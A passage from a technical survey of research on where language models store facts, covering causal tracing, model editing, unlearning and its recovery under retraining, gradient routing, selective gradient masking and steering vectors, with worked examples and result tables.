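An average map can peak in the middle layers even if many individual facts peak elsewhere. Hase and colleagues found this in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. ROME and a related method usually edit GPT-J in layers 4 to 9, but the traces of many facts peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If an edit has to be made where the fact is stored, editing layers 4 to 9 should fail more often for these facts.

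They tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they ran ROME separately at each of nine layers, from the model's first to its last, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that restoration recovers. If restoring some layers raised the probability of "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461/0.922 = 0.5. The rewrite score is the share of the possible gain that the edit achieves. If an edit raised the probability of "Paris" from 0.2 to 0.6, the score would be 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

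At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Together they explained 94.8 per cent, only 0.1 percentage points more than the choice of layer alone.

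ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the 94.7 per cent must reflect its failure there, and the other layers left little variation for tracing to predict. Rewordings are a harder test, with more room for scores to differ. On those, the layer explained 27.9 per cent of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3 per cent, so tracing did slightly better but was still a poor predictor.

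Another possible objection is that replacing a fact is the wrong task, and that knowing its location might help more with erasing it. Hase and colleagues therefore tried five tasks with each of four methods: ROME; MEMIT, a variant that spreads the change over several layers; fine-tuning one layer; and fine-tuning five layers. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

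| Task | Aim of the edit | Most variance that tracing added, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when the name is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable when the name is noisy | 3.2 |

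Causal tracing helped most with fact forcing, which copies the conditions of tracing and has little practical use. Even for fact forcing, choosing an early-to-middle layer without using the trace worked better. For erasure, tracing was almost no help, and scoring the erasures on rewordings raised its contribution only to 0.5 points.

The result held when Hase and colleagues looked only at the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where tracing added 0.2 points. They ran this check because facts might be spread across every layer, in which case any edit would hit part of its target. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and with a different localisation method, which sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

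Some people who use ROME skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in language models, applied ROME at an editing library's default layer.

### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the layers that supply it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, and later layers respond to the total. Suppose layers 10 to 14 each add 1 unit towards "Seattle". A trace would identify those layers. An edit at layer 6 that adds 12 units towards "Paris" outweighs their 5, although layer 6 contributed nothing to the original answer. In a real network, layers 10 to 14 also receive the edited vector and may respond to it differently.

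On this account, the tracing and editing results are both correct, because tracing finds where information about the answer passes during one run of the network, while editing finds places where a change to the network can alter the answer. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. Hase and colleagues say more loosely that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They also note that, because rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, one would expect the place where information enters to matter more than it does.

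A successful edit is weak evidence that the fact is stored at the edited location, because the same edit might have succeeded elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examine the same problem for edits to activations.

The override is a worse problem for removal, because in the example the 5 units towards "Seattle" are still there after the edit. Rewrite scores cannot detect them because the answer has changed. A different prompt might still draw on this old contribution, and a little training might make the model answer "Seattle" again.

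### Can these methods find memorised text?

Causal tracing is only one way to locate a fact, and a better method might still guide editing. But judging a method's accuracy requires knowing where the fact is actually stored. Boglioni and colleagues point out that comparing two methods shows only whether they agree.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, got around this by choosing where a model would store new sentences. They took 156 definitions of things that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked a small random set of MLP units and trained only those units' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether five localisation methods could identify the chosen units.

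When the units to be found were 1 per cent of those in Pythia-6.9B, an open model, picking the same number at random would find 1.0 per cent of them. Picking the units with the largest contributions found 7.9 per cent. Two methods adapted from pruning, which removes units a network can do without, found 36.8 and 39.9 per cent. The better of the two found 76.4 per cent when it selected 5 per cent of the model's units.

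A second test used text that the models had memorised in ordinary training. Chang and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B the first 32 tokens of a memorised passage and checked whether it produced the next 48. They then switched off the units that a method had picked out as storing the passage. Switching units off gives an experimenter much less freedom than retraining them, so it's harder to remove a passage by changing units that don't store it. With the best method, switching off 0.5 per cent of the units made the model forget 57.7 per cent of the tokens on average.

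The methods located a small set of units that helped to produce a given memorised passage, but the same units also helped to produce other memorised passages. No method could erase one passage cleanly while keeping the rest.

### Does the right location help with unlearning?

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, extended the question from single edits to unlearning by fine-tuning. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and tried to make two models forget a tenth of it: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, an open research model. Each unit in an MLP adds a value vector to the output, scaled by the unit's activation. With each of three localisation methods, the researchers selected 10 per cent of these vectors for retraining. For comparison, they also selected 10 per cent at random.

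An unlearning method can always make a model forget more by damaging it more, so they mixed the weights of the original and treated models in varying proportions and measured forgetting and retention at each step. The area under the resulting curve summarises the trade-off, with higher scores being better. The random choice scored higher than all three methods, with 0.529 against 0.491 to 0.525 in Llama and 0.582 against 0.508 to 0.542 in OLMo. In two follow-up tests, one method beat the random choice by 0.005, but it caused less forgetting than the random choice when they compared the models at equal general performance.

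Lee and colleagues tested whether the methods had just picked the wrong vectors by building a case in which they knew the right ones. They first trained a model on the facts to be kept, then taught it the remaining facts while allowing only a random 10 per cent of the value vectors to change. They then tried to remove those remaining facts by retraining either the same vectors or a different 10 per cent.

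Targeting the vectors that had learned the facts, rather than other vectors, made no detectable difference. The 16 comparisons covered both models, four unlearning methods and two measures, and all gave p-values of at least 0.3. With one method in Llama, the score was 0.619 for the vectors that had learned the facts and 0.625 for the others. Five runs per setting are too few to prove that the two choices are equivalent, but any advantage from knowing the location was too small to matter much on these measures.

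The output of an MLP is a sum, which helps explain this. Suppose a prompt activates one unit at strength 2 and another at strength 1, and learning a fact added d to the first unit's value vector. Subtracting d from that vector removes the fact's contribution of 2d, but subtracting 2d from the other unit's vector has the same effect on this prompt. When Lee and colleagues trained value vectors directly to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the facts, the wrong vectors could match these outputs about as closely as the right ones.

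But the cancellation in this example depends on the prompt. If a reworded prompt activates only the first unit, the whole contribution returns. If an unrelated prompt activates only the second unit, that unit adds an unwanted −2d. Two unlearning methods with the same score might therefore differ under indirect prompts or after retraining. The scores don't show whether they do, because they measure forgetting and retention before anyone tries to recover the facts.

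The experiment is also a limited model of ordinary training, because it confined the new facts to a tenth of the value vectors and left attention out.

### Looking a fact up and producing the answer

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that knowing where a fact is stored does help if one looks for the right components. Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues instead divide recall into two stages. Given "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of", lookup components add the sport to the representation of the name, and output components carry it to the end of the prompt and turn it into a word. Disabling the output components blocks one route to the answer but leaves the sport in the activations, so another prompt format might still retrieve it.

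They worked with Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B from Google and Llama 3 8B from Meta. To find the lookup stage, they trained a probe after every layer to identify each athlete's sport, using a dataset of 1,567 athletes in three sports. The probe's accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma 7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they selected the MLPs in those layers.

CounterFact has too many possible answers for this kind of probe, so they first looked for components that affect the answer directly, and then for the MLPs that affect it through those components.

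They then fine-tuned only the chosen components, keeping the number of trainable weights about the same for lookup, causal tracing and the random choice. The table shows the results, as percentages, of making the models forget that basketball players play basketball. The multiple-choice column shows how often the models still chose basketball from a list of answers. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

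| Weights trained | Still answers "basketball" | Other athletes correct | Chooses basketball in multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Training the components selected by causal tracing suppressed most of the direct answers, but nearly all of them returned when the question format changed. The suppression lasted far better when the lookup MLPs were trained, and it also lasted well when the whole model was trained. The questions offered four sports, so a model guessing evenly would choose basketball 25 per cent of the time, and both the lookup and whole-model versions chose it less often than that. The lower score, 11.0 per cent, therefore suggests that the model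 had learned to avoid basketball, and is not evidence that it knew less than the model that scored 19.6 per cent.

The lookup method had a clearer lead when Guo and colleagues edited the model to give 16 or 64 individual athletes a wrong sport. They report that its edits carried over to multiple-choice questions better than those from any other choice of components, by more than 40 percentage points. On CounterFact, its edits also carried over best to paraphrases when all the facts were edited together. When they edited 64 facts in four batches, a random choice of components did better on paraphrases, though not on multiple choice.

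In the relearning test, researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the altered athletes, then tested them on the other half. Up to 63 per cent of the supposedly lost knowledge returned after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent returned after lookup edits. Here too, training the whole model, all MLPs or random components was competitive with lookup edits. The test didn't distinguish the methods on CounterFact, where no model recovered more than 7 per cent.

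Probes gave similar results. After edits guided by causal tracing, a probe on the early layers could still identify the original sport almost every time, while lookup edits left the least trace of it. Part of this difference follows from the network's structure. Activations pass from early layers to late ones, so retraining a late layer can't change what an early layer contains. But this is also central to Guo and colleagues' argument, because whatever the early layers contain is available to every later component.

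Their evidence about which components causal tracing selects is more mixed. In Gemma 7B, it mainly selected late MLPs, but in Gemma 2 9B it also selected some from the lookup stage. For one set of 16 CounterFact facts, it selected 36 per cent of the lookup weights and 30 per cent of the output weights. Causal tracing therefore does not always select only the output stage, and some of the poor results may come from editing a mixture of the two stages.

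Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result using a different method in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They found hundreds of individual vectors in the weights of two open language models that each encode a concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Directly deleting the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

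### Four meanings of location

These studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they use "where a fact is stored" in three senses. Hase and colleagues mean the place where information about the answer passes through the network. Lee and colleagues mean the weights that changed when the model learned the fact, as do Chang and colleagues in their first test. Guo and colleagues mean the stage of the computation that supplies the fact. All three differ from the set of layers where an edit succeeds, which covers most of the network.

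Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not predict which layer to edit. Guo and colleagues likewise found that edits guided by it often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse. The two groups measure success differently. Hase and colleagues used the probability of the answer on a given prompt, and by that measure editing nearly any layer works. Differences between locations appear when the format changes or someone retrains the model.

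Lee and colleagues' result seems harder to reconcile with Guo's, since even retraining the correct weights gave no advantage, but both could be right. Both of Lee and colleagues' regions were random samples of value vectors from the entire model, so each included early and late layers in similar proportions. They therefore tested whether it matters which individual vectors one retrains, whereas Guo and colleagues tested whether it matters which stage one retrains. The answers could differ because one vector can replace another within a layer, but a late layer can't prevent an early one from supplying the fact.

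The evidence against training only output components is therefore stronger than the evidence for training only lookup components, since the latter had a much smaller lead over training everything. Lookup components are also hard to find. The probe method requires a question with a few possible answers, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns that a location found before further training can be misleading once that training starts.

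Neither Lee's experiment nor Guo's shows whether removing a fact from the exact weights where it was learned lasts longer than cancelling its effect by changing other weights. Testing this requires a model in which the fact's location is known in advance, and an attempt to restore the fact after the edit.

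## Language models trained to keep knowledge apart

Researchers can choose before training where a network will store its knowledge of a subject, as Lee and colleagues did, by controlling which texts can change which weights. Similar experiments have also tested whether the knowledge comes back after removal, and one study used the technique to vary how much two subjects share.

### Gradient routing

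For each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increased. It then moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction. Suppose a network has two weights and a biology article produces the gradient (0.4, −0.2). With a step size of 0.1, the weights change by −0.04 and +0.02. If we first multiply the gradient by a mask of (1, 0), only the first weight changes, so whatever the network learns from the article goes into that weight, though the second weight still helps to process the article.

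Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, gave this idea a general form. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, works backwards from the loss L. A component v affects the loss through every component u that receives its output, so its gradient is a sum over those components. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a factor α, which the experimenter can set differently for each piece of text:

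∂L/∂v = Σᵤ α(v,u) · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the gradient from u back to v. The factors apply only to the backward pass, so they don't change the network's output at that step.

Cloud and colleagues' smallest demonstration used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. The images were handwritten digits and the code had 32 numbers. Digits 0 to 4 could train only one half of the code and digits 5 to 9 only the other half, and a penalty discouraged the network from using more of the code than it needed. A separate decoder trained on the second half alone could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation doesn't arise by default. When they trained an ordinary autoencoder on one set of digits, its code was also good enough to reconstruct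 the other set.

They then tried the method on a single word in a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next token was "California", they let the gradient pass through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, "California" was the token most closely aligned with this dimension, but Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento were also among the closest, although only "California" had been routed there. Adding a number to this dimension made the model write about California.

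Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for this spread to related text. Once the chosen weights have learned something useful about California, they also reduce the loss on sentences about Sacramento. That leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they are less likely to learn the same thing.

Absorption matters for removal because labels are never complete. In a test on children's stories, the unwanted data were the fifth of the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. The researchers added extra units to a 28-million-parameter model and routed the updates from the unwanted stories towards those units. After training, they deleted the units and repaired the model by training it briefly on the other stories. When some of the tree stories had no label, this method removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering, which means training a new model without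 the labelled stories. The advantage remained after retraining on 64 tree stories.

A competing design sent each story through one of two MLPs in each layer, so unlabelled tree stories trained only the MLP that would remain after the other was deleted. When any labels were missing, the deletion lowered the model's loss on tree stories.

With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best. Routing did no better than RMU after a correction for the general damage it had caused, but combining the two worked better than either alone.

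The damage was more obvious in a model with 700 million parameters. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", into 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the rest of the model had come to depend on them. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text and then retrained it on two virology documents. The loss was still 0.18 above its original value on virology text, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text, so the deletion had also removed something specific to virology.

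### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The original method usually blocks the gradient at a unit's activation. This protects the weights leading into the unit, but the weights leading out of it can still change, because their gradients don't pass through the activation. The blocking also distorts the gradients that reach earlier layers. Selective gradient masking computes all the gradients as usual, then discards the updates to weights that a given text isn't supposed to change.

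To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one attention head and 64 MLP units in each layer. Each article then belonged to one of three categories:

| Article | Weights that process it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Random tenth of the other articles | All except the reserved weights | General weights only |
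| Remaining nine tenths | All | All |

The articles in the middle row train the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the researchers set those weights to zero.

They measured absorption in smaller models trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label and could change any weight. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens. The equivalent of less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text had therefore leaked into the remaining weights. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. To check the mechanism, the researchers computed gradients without masks and found that Spanish text still produced gradients mainly in the weights reserved for it.

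The next table gives the results for the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model. A loss is hard to interpret by itself, so the first three columns of figures express it as the share of the full training compute that an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The related subjects are medicine, chemistry and earth science.

| Model | Biology (%) | Related subjects (%) | General subjects (%) | Biology text needed to relearn (tokens) |
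|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 1 | 62 | 95 | 92 million |
| Trained without biology | 4–5 | 93 | 110 | 85 million |
| Trained without biology or related subjects | 4–5 | 33 | 115 | 92 million |

The filtered models exceed 100 per cent on general subjects because the compute saved by filtering was used to train them on more general text. The masked model lost more knowledge of biology than either filtered model, and kept much more knowledge of related subjects than the strictly filtered one. It also needed as much text to relearn biology as a model never trained on the biology articles needed to learn it, whereas an ordinary model treated with RMU needed only 13 million tokens.

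The masked model was slightly worse at general subjects, which alone might have made it learn biology more slowly. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test against filtered models that they had stopped training early, when their general performance was similar to the masked model's. The masked model still needed about as much text to learn biology as the one trained without it. However, its biology loss fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

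A more serious complication is that the masked model never learned much biology. Before the reserved weights were deleted, its performance on biology matched that of an ordinary model given 15 per cent of the compute. A looser version reserved 256 MLP units per layer and let biology articles change the word embeddings and the MLPs' output weights as well. This raised the figure to 70 per cent before deletion and left 12 per cent afterwards. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), a successor that gives each kind of data its own removable module, reports a similar trade-off, in which letting this data also change the shared weights improves the ability but weakens the separation. The durable removal in the table therefore comes from a model that had less biology knowledge to remove than an ordinary one.

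### Separate weights scattered through the network

Selective gradient masking keeps knowledge of biology both compact and separate. The reserved weights form whole units and heads, and training on the labelled biology articles changes only those weights. The method's success doesn't show which of these properties matters. In LACUNA, the set of models in which Boglioni and colleagues planted the details of invented people, the knowledge is separate but not compact, because each group's 5 per cent of the weights is scattered randomly across nearly every layer.

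The researchers continued training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with 1.4 billion tokens about the invented people and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them. They aimed to remove the email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers of three groups of people while keeping those of three other groups. They tested only details that the models had memorised.

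They compared four methods. SimNPO trains the model to give the unwanted answers a low probability and can change any weight. MemFlex uses gradients to look for parts of the network where the unwanted and wanted knowledge differ, then changes only those parts. AlphaEdit builds on ROME and is designed to keep its edits from affecting other facts. OracleGrad is given the true location of the unwanted knowledge. It raises the loss on the unwanted answers and lowers it on the other answers, but can change only the weights assigned to the groups to be forgotten.

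A localisation score measures whether a method changed the right weights. It is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forgotten groups' sets shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A method with no preference scores 0.5. The researchers tried several ways of measuring change and gave each method its best result. This table shows the 1-billion-parameter model after the removal of email addresses:

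| Method | Localisation score | Unwanted answer tokens still correct (%) | Wanted answer tokens correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

OracleGrad's localisation score is high by design, since it could change only the weights that had learned the answers. SimNPO's score is more informative, because the method suppressed most of the answers while changing the weights that had learned them only slightly more than the rest.

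In the larger model, SimNPO also caused much more collateral damage than OracleGrad. SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail removed. With OracleGrad, the score changed by between -1.5 and +0.7 points.

The researchers tested whether the forgotten details would return by training each treated model to answer questions about other invented people. The model had memorised these people's details, and nobody had tried to remove them. This retraining changed only the last two layers and never included the forgotten details, so any that came back must have survived in the model. The researchers then asked about each of 100 forgotten people 200 times and counted a leak if the correct detail appeared even once.

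For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked heavily, SimNPO leaked less and OracleGrad leaked least. But SimNPO resisted as well as OracleGrad on phone numbers and licence numbers, even though its localisation score was equally poor there. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model. Precise targeting therefore isn't always necessary to pass this test.

The test was also fairly weak. The larger model leaked much less than the smaller one for every kind of detail, but Boglioni and colleagues can't tell whether this was because of its size or because the test was weak. The same people's details tended to leak after both SimNPO and OracleGrad, so some details may be hard to remove no matter where one edits the model.

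OracleGrad's advantage on email addresses can't come from compactness, because its weights were scattered just as widely as those of the other methods. It had instead a list of weights not used for the people whose information was to be kept. The researchers also tried assigning whole attention heads and MLP units to each group, and the models memorised about equally well, so compactness made little difference to learning either.

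However, OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in their training objective as well as in the weights they can change, so some of OracleGrad's success could come from its objective or from changing fewer weights. A fairer control would apply OracleGrad's objective to an equally large set of wrong weights and run the same leak test.

### Why planted locations may help when traced ones do not

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing doesn't predict where an edit will work. This seems to conflict with LACUNA, but they judged edits only by the model's answers. SimNPO also did well on LACUNA by that standard, even though its localisation score was close to chance. The location of the stored knowledge matters more when someone tries to recover the answer.

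AlphaEdit edited early and middle layers that earlier tracing work had recommended, and it scored 0.500. LACUNA's target weights are spread evenly over the eligible layers, so even a perfect method for choosing layers would score about 0.5, because the layers it chose would contain the same proportion of target weights as those it rejected. AlphaEdit's score shows that it could not identify individual weights, but it doesn't show that tracing picks the wrong layers for ordinary facts, which may not be spread evenly.

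Lee and colleagues' result is harder to set aside, because they had the control that LACUNA lacks, and retraining the wrong weights worked as well as retraining the right ones. They didn't try to restore the facts, so they would have missed a difference in how durable the removal was. Another possible explanation is that the model had already used all its weights to learn the facts to be kept, so the value vectors that later learned the unwanted facts held both kinds of fact. Lee and colleagues knew where the unwanted facts had been added, but not whether those weights held anything else.

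If this explanation is right, a location is useful when it identifies weights that the retained knowledge doesn't need. The place where a fact had its largest effect, or where training last changed something, may not meet this condition. LACUNA meets it only partly, because training on ordinary text could change every weight, including those assigned to the invented people.

### Varying how much biology shares with other subjects

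Separate weights don't guarantee separate activations. Boglioni and colleagues found that AlphaEdit couldn't separate the people to be forgotten from those to be kept when the questions about both had the same format, even though each group had its own weights. AlphaEdit works through activations, and the two groups' activations overlapped too much.

Wybitul and colleagues tested the effect of such overlap by changing the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same. They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the training steps. They used the masking only to vary how separately the models represented biology, and didn't delete the reserved weights afterwards.

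To check that this had worked, they ran articles from each subject through the models, averaged the final layer's activations over each article, and compared the clouds of points for the different subjects. The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between them. The maximum mean discrepancy compares the clouds' averages after a nonlinear transformation, so it can also detect differences in shape. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto random lines and measures how far one cloud's points would have to move along those lines to match the other's.

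All three showed that biology became more separate from general subjects as the share of masked training rose. The biggest change came between 40 and 60 per cent, which divided the models into a more entangled and a less entangled group. Biology also became more separate from medicine, chemistry and earth science, by about two thirds as much. As a control, the researchers compared these related subjects with general ones, both of which the masking had treated alike. The related and general subjects also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology and general subjects did. Absorption may explain this, since articles on medicine contain unlabelled biology.

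They then applied RMU and two other unlearning methods, none of which had any information about how the models had been trained. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, above all on tokens that the model predicts confidently, while training on general subjects. Weight divergence regularisation trains on general subjects while pushing the weights away from their starting values:

loss = loss on general text − λ · √(average squared change in the weights)

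The constant λ sets the strength of the push.

The next table shows how much less the loss on general subjects had risen in the least entangled models than in the fully entangled one by the time the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

| Method | Reduction in damage | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | None |
| RMU | About 4 times | The 20 per cent model did as well as the least entangled group |
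| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times | The error ranges overlap |

The effect is small for weight divergence regularisation, perhaps because its objective doesn't refer to biology. Without targeting biology's representation, the method gains less when that representation is separate. For RMU, a fourfold reduction in damage to general subjects is small in absolute terms, because that damage was already about a hundredth of the damage from weight divergence regularisation.

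Related subjects are a harder test because they are closest to biology and the unlearning methods did not train on them. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage to the most entangled model. With weight divergence regularisation, the average results were in the expected order but the error ranges overlapped. The RMU results had no clear order.

This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage, since earlier studies compared different data or different unlearning methods. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the intervention changes more than entanglement. It also concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, and it may leave the model with less of that knowledge to remove, as it did in the experiment by Shilov and colleagues. The models started with different losses, so the study measured each model's change from its own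 starting point. A 0.4 increase in loss may not represent the same amount of forgotten knowledge in a model that started out good at biology as in one that started out poor at it.

The study also did not test whether the unlearned models' knowledge of biology came back. It measured how much other knowledge they lost, which does not show how quickly they could recover biology. A less entangled concept might be easier to remove cleanly but just as easy to restore.

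### Entities with aligned representations in ordinary models

In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied two models that had not been trained to keep knowledge apart, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They looked for pairs of entities, such as people, places and medical terms, with similar representations. For each entity, they averaged the activations at its name over several fixed phrasings and applied whitening, the rescaling that LEACE also uses. They counted two entities as aligned if the cosine between their vectors reached 0.9 in at least one layer.

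They then made the models forget one set of entities and tested their knowledge of others. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the average drop in score across two models, three subject areas and two unlearning methods.

| Entities removed | Fall for entities aligned with the first request | Fall for unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the tested entities | 0.331 | 0.082 |
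| Same number, chosen at random | 0.052 | 0.027 |

The effect ranged from 0.145 to 0.569, and Llama was damaged more than Qwen in every comparison. Some failures were bizarre, such as one treated model describing Australia as a science fiction film and defining a child as a web framework.

The names in aligned pairs usually shared few letter sequences, with an average overlap of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were moderately similar in meaning, at 0.66, as measured with a separate language model. Screening a removal request for similar words would therefore miss many of the entities at risk.

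These results fit the idea that shared representations spread damage, but they are correlational. The researchers selected pairs that were already aligned and did not test whether changing the alignment changed the damage. Aligned entities may also resemble each other in ways these measures missed. The random requests matched the others in number but not in how much the model forgot, so stronger forgetting could explain some of the difference.

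How one measures alignment also matters. In a sample of 30 pairs from Llama, the average cosine was 0.9996 when the model processed only the names. When the names appeared in questions, it was 0.26, compared with about 0.13 for pairs involving unrelated entities. Both figures cover only the layers in which each pair had counted as aligned. A model can therefore represent two names almost identically in isolation but much more distinctly in context.

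In a test that comes closer to an intervention, Li and colleagues retrained a damaged model to restore the entities it should have kept while continuing to suppress the requested ones. Adding a term that pushed the aligned representations apart lowered the score for the requested entities from 0.450 to 0.367, while the score for the restored entities hardly changed, from 0.817 to 0.800. Separating the representations made it easier to restore one set without the other, at least in this one setting.

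### How closely planted knowledge resembles ordinary knowledge

Some of what happens in these specially trained models probably happens in ordinary ones too. Absorption occurs because once some weights predict a text well, the others have less to learn from it, which is true of training in general. In LACUNA, the models' scores on general tests changed little after the invented people's details were planted. A classifier trained to distinguish the assigned weights from the rest by their values did barely better than guessing (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.485 against 0.438), so planting the details did not make those weights obviously different from the others.

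But the restrictions made learning harder. When Boglioni and colleagues gave each group of people only 1 or 2 per cent of the eligible weights, neither model memorised enough details to be usable. Even with 5 per cent, the models memorised fewer details than they did without restrictions. Unrestricted training probably spreads such details across more weights, and Chang and colleagues found that the units behind one memorised passage also help to produce others. Ordinary models may therefore contain no set of weights as separate as the one OracleGrad was given.

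How much a model loses by keeping knowledge apart also depends on the kind of knowledge. An invented licence number is arbitrary, so keeping it separate does little harm. Biology overlaps with medicine and chemistry, and a model that can't share what it learns between them has to learn some of it twice or do without. The biology experiments are closer to the removals people want, but they used small models and measured only the loss on text, which may not reflect what a model can do with its knowledge.

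These experiments therefore show more about what separation would make possible than about how separate knowledge is in existing models. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that it may be better to confine sensitive data to chosen weights during training than to let it spread and look for it later. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends gradient routing to models with up to 32 billion parameters. It routes new learning into removable modules attached to a frozen model, which can keep new behaviour separate but leaves whatever the model learned earlier where it was.

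## Steering and switching off features in language models

Biology and personal details were separate in the previous section's models because researchers had controlled the training. Most people who want to suppress a concept have a model that was already trained without such control. The option that takes the least compute is to steer the model while it runs.

### Building a steering vector

The usual recipe starts from pairs of examples that differ only in the concept. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrate it with honesty. One example is the question "Is the sky often blue?" followed by "Yes", and the other is the same question followed by "No". The experimenter records one layer's activations at each answer and subtracts the second from the first. Averaging over n pairs gives the steering vector:

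s = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Both examples contain the same question, so most of its contribution cancels. Dividing s by its length gives a unit vector v, and there are two common ways to apply it to an activation h:

- addition: h + αv
- projection: h − (v·h)v

A negative α weakens the concept. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, whereas projection removes however much of v an activation contains.

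Suppose two examples with a concept have activations (4, 1) and (4, 3), and the matching examples without it have (0, 1) and (0, 3). Both differences are (4, 0), so v = (1, 0). Projecting out v moves (4, 3) to (0, 3), the activation of the matching example without the concept. Adding αv with α = −4 does the same, but it also moves (0, 3) to (−4, 3), even though that example never contained the concept.

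Projection assumes that activations have a zero component along v when the text lacks the concept. LEACE avoids this assumption by setting that component to its average. *Representation Surgery* (2024) also connects erasure to steering. It derives the smallest affine change (multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant vector) that steers activations towards a target concept with a guarantee of erasure.

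### When one direction is not enough

Now suppose the concept takes one of two forms, with activations (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the activation without it is (0, 0). The average difference is (2, 2), so v is about (0.71, 0.71). Projecting out v sends (4, 0) to (2, −2) and (0, 4) to (−2, 2). Both results are still about 2.8 units from (0, 0), and removing the remaining difference takes a second projection.

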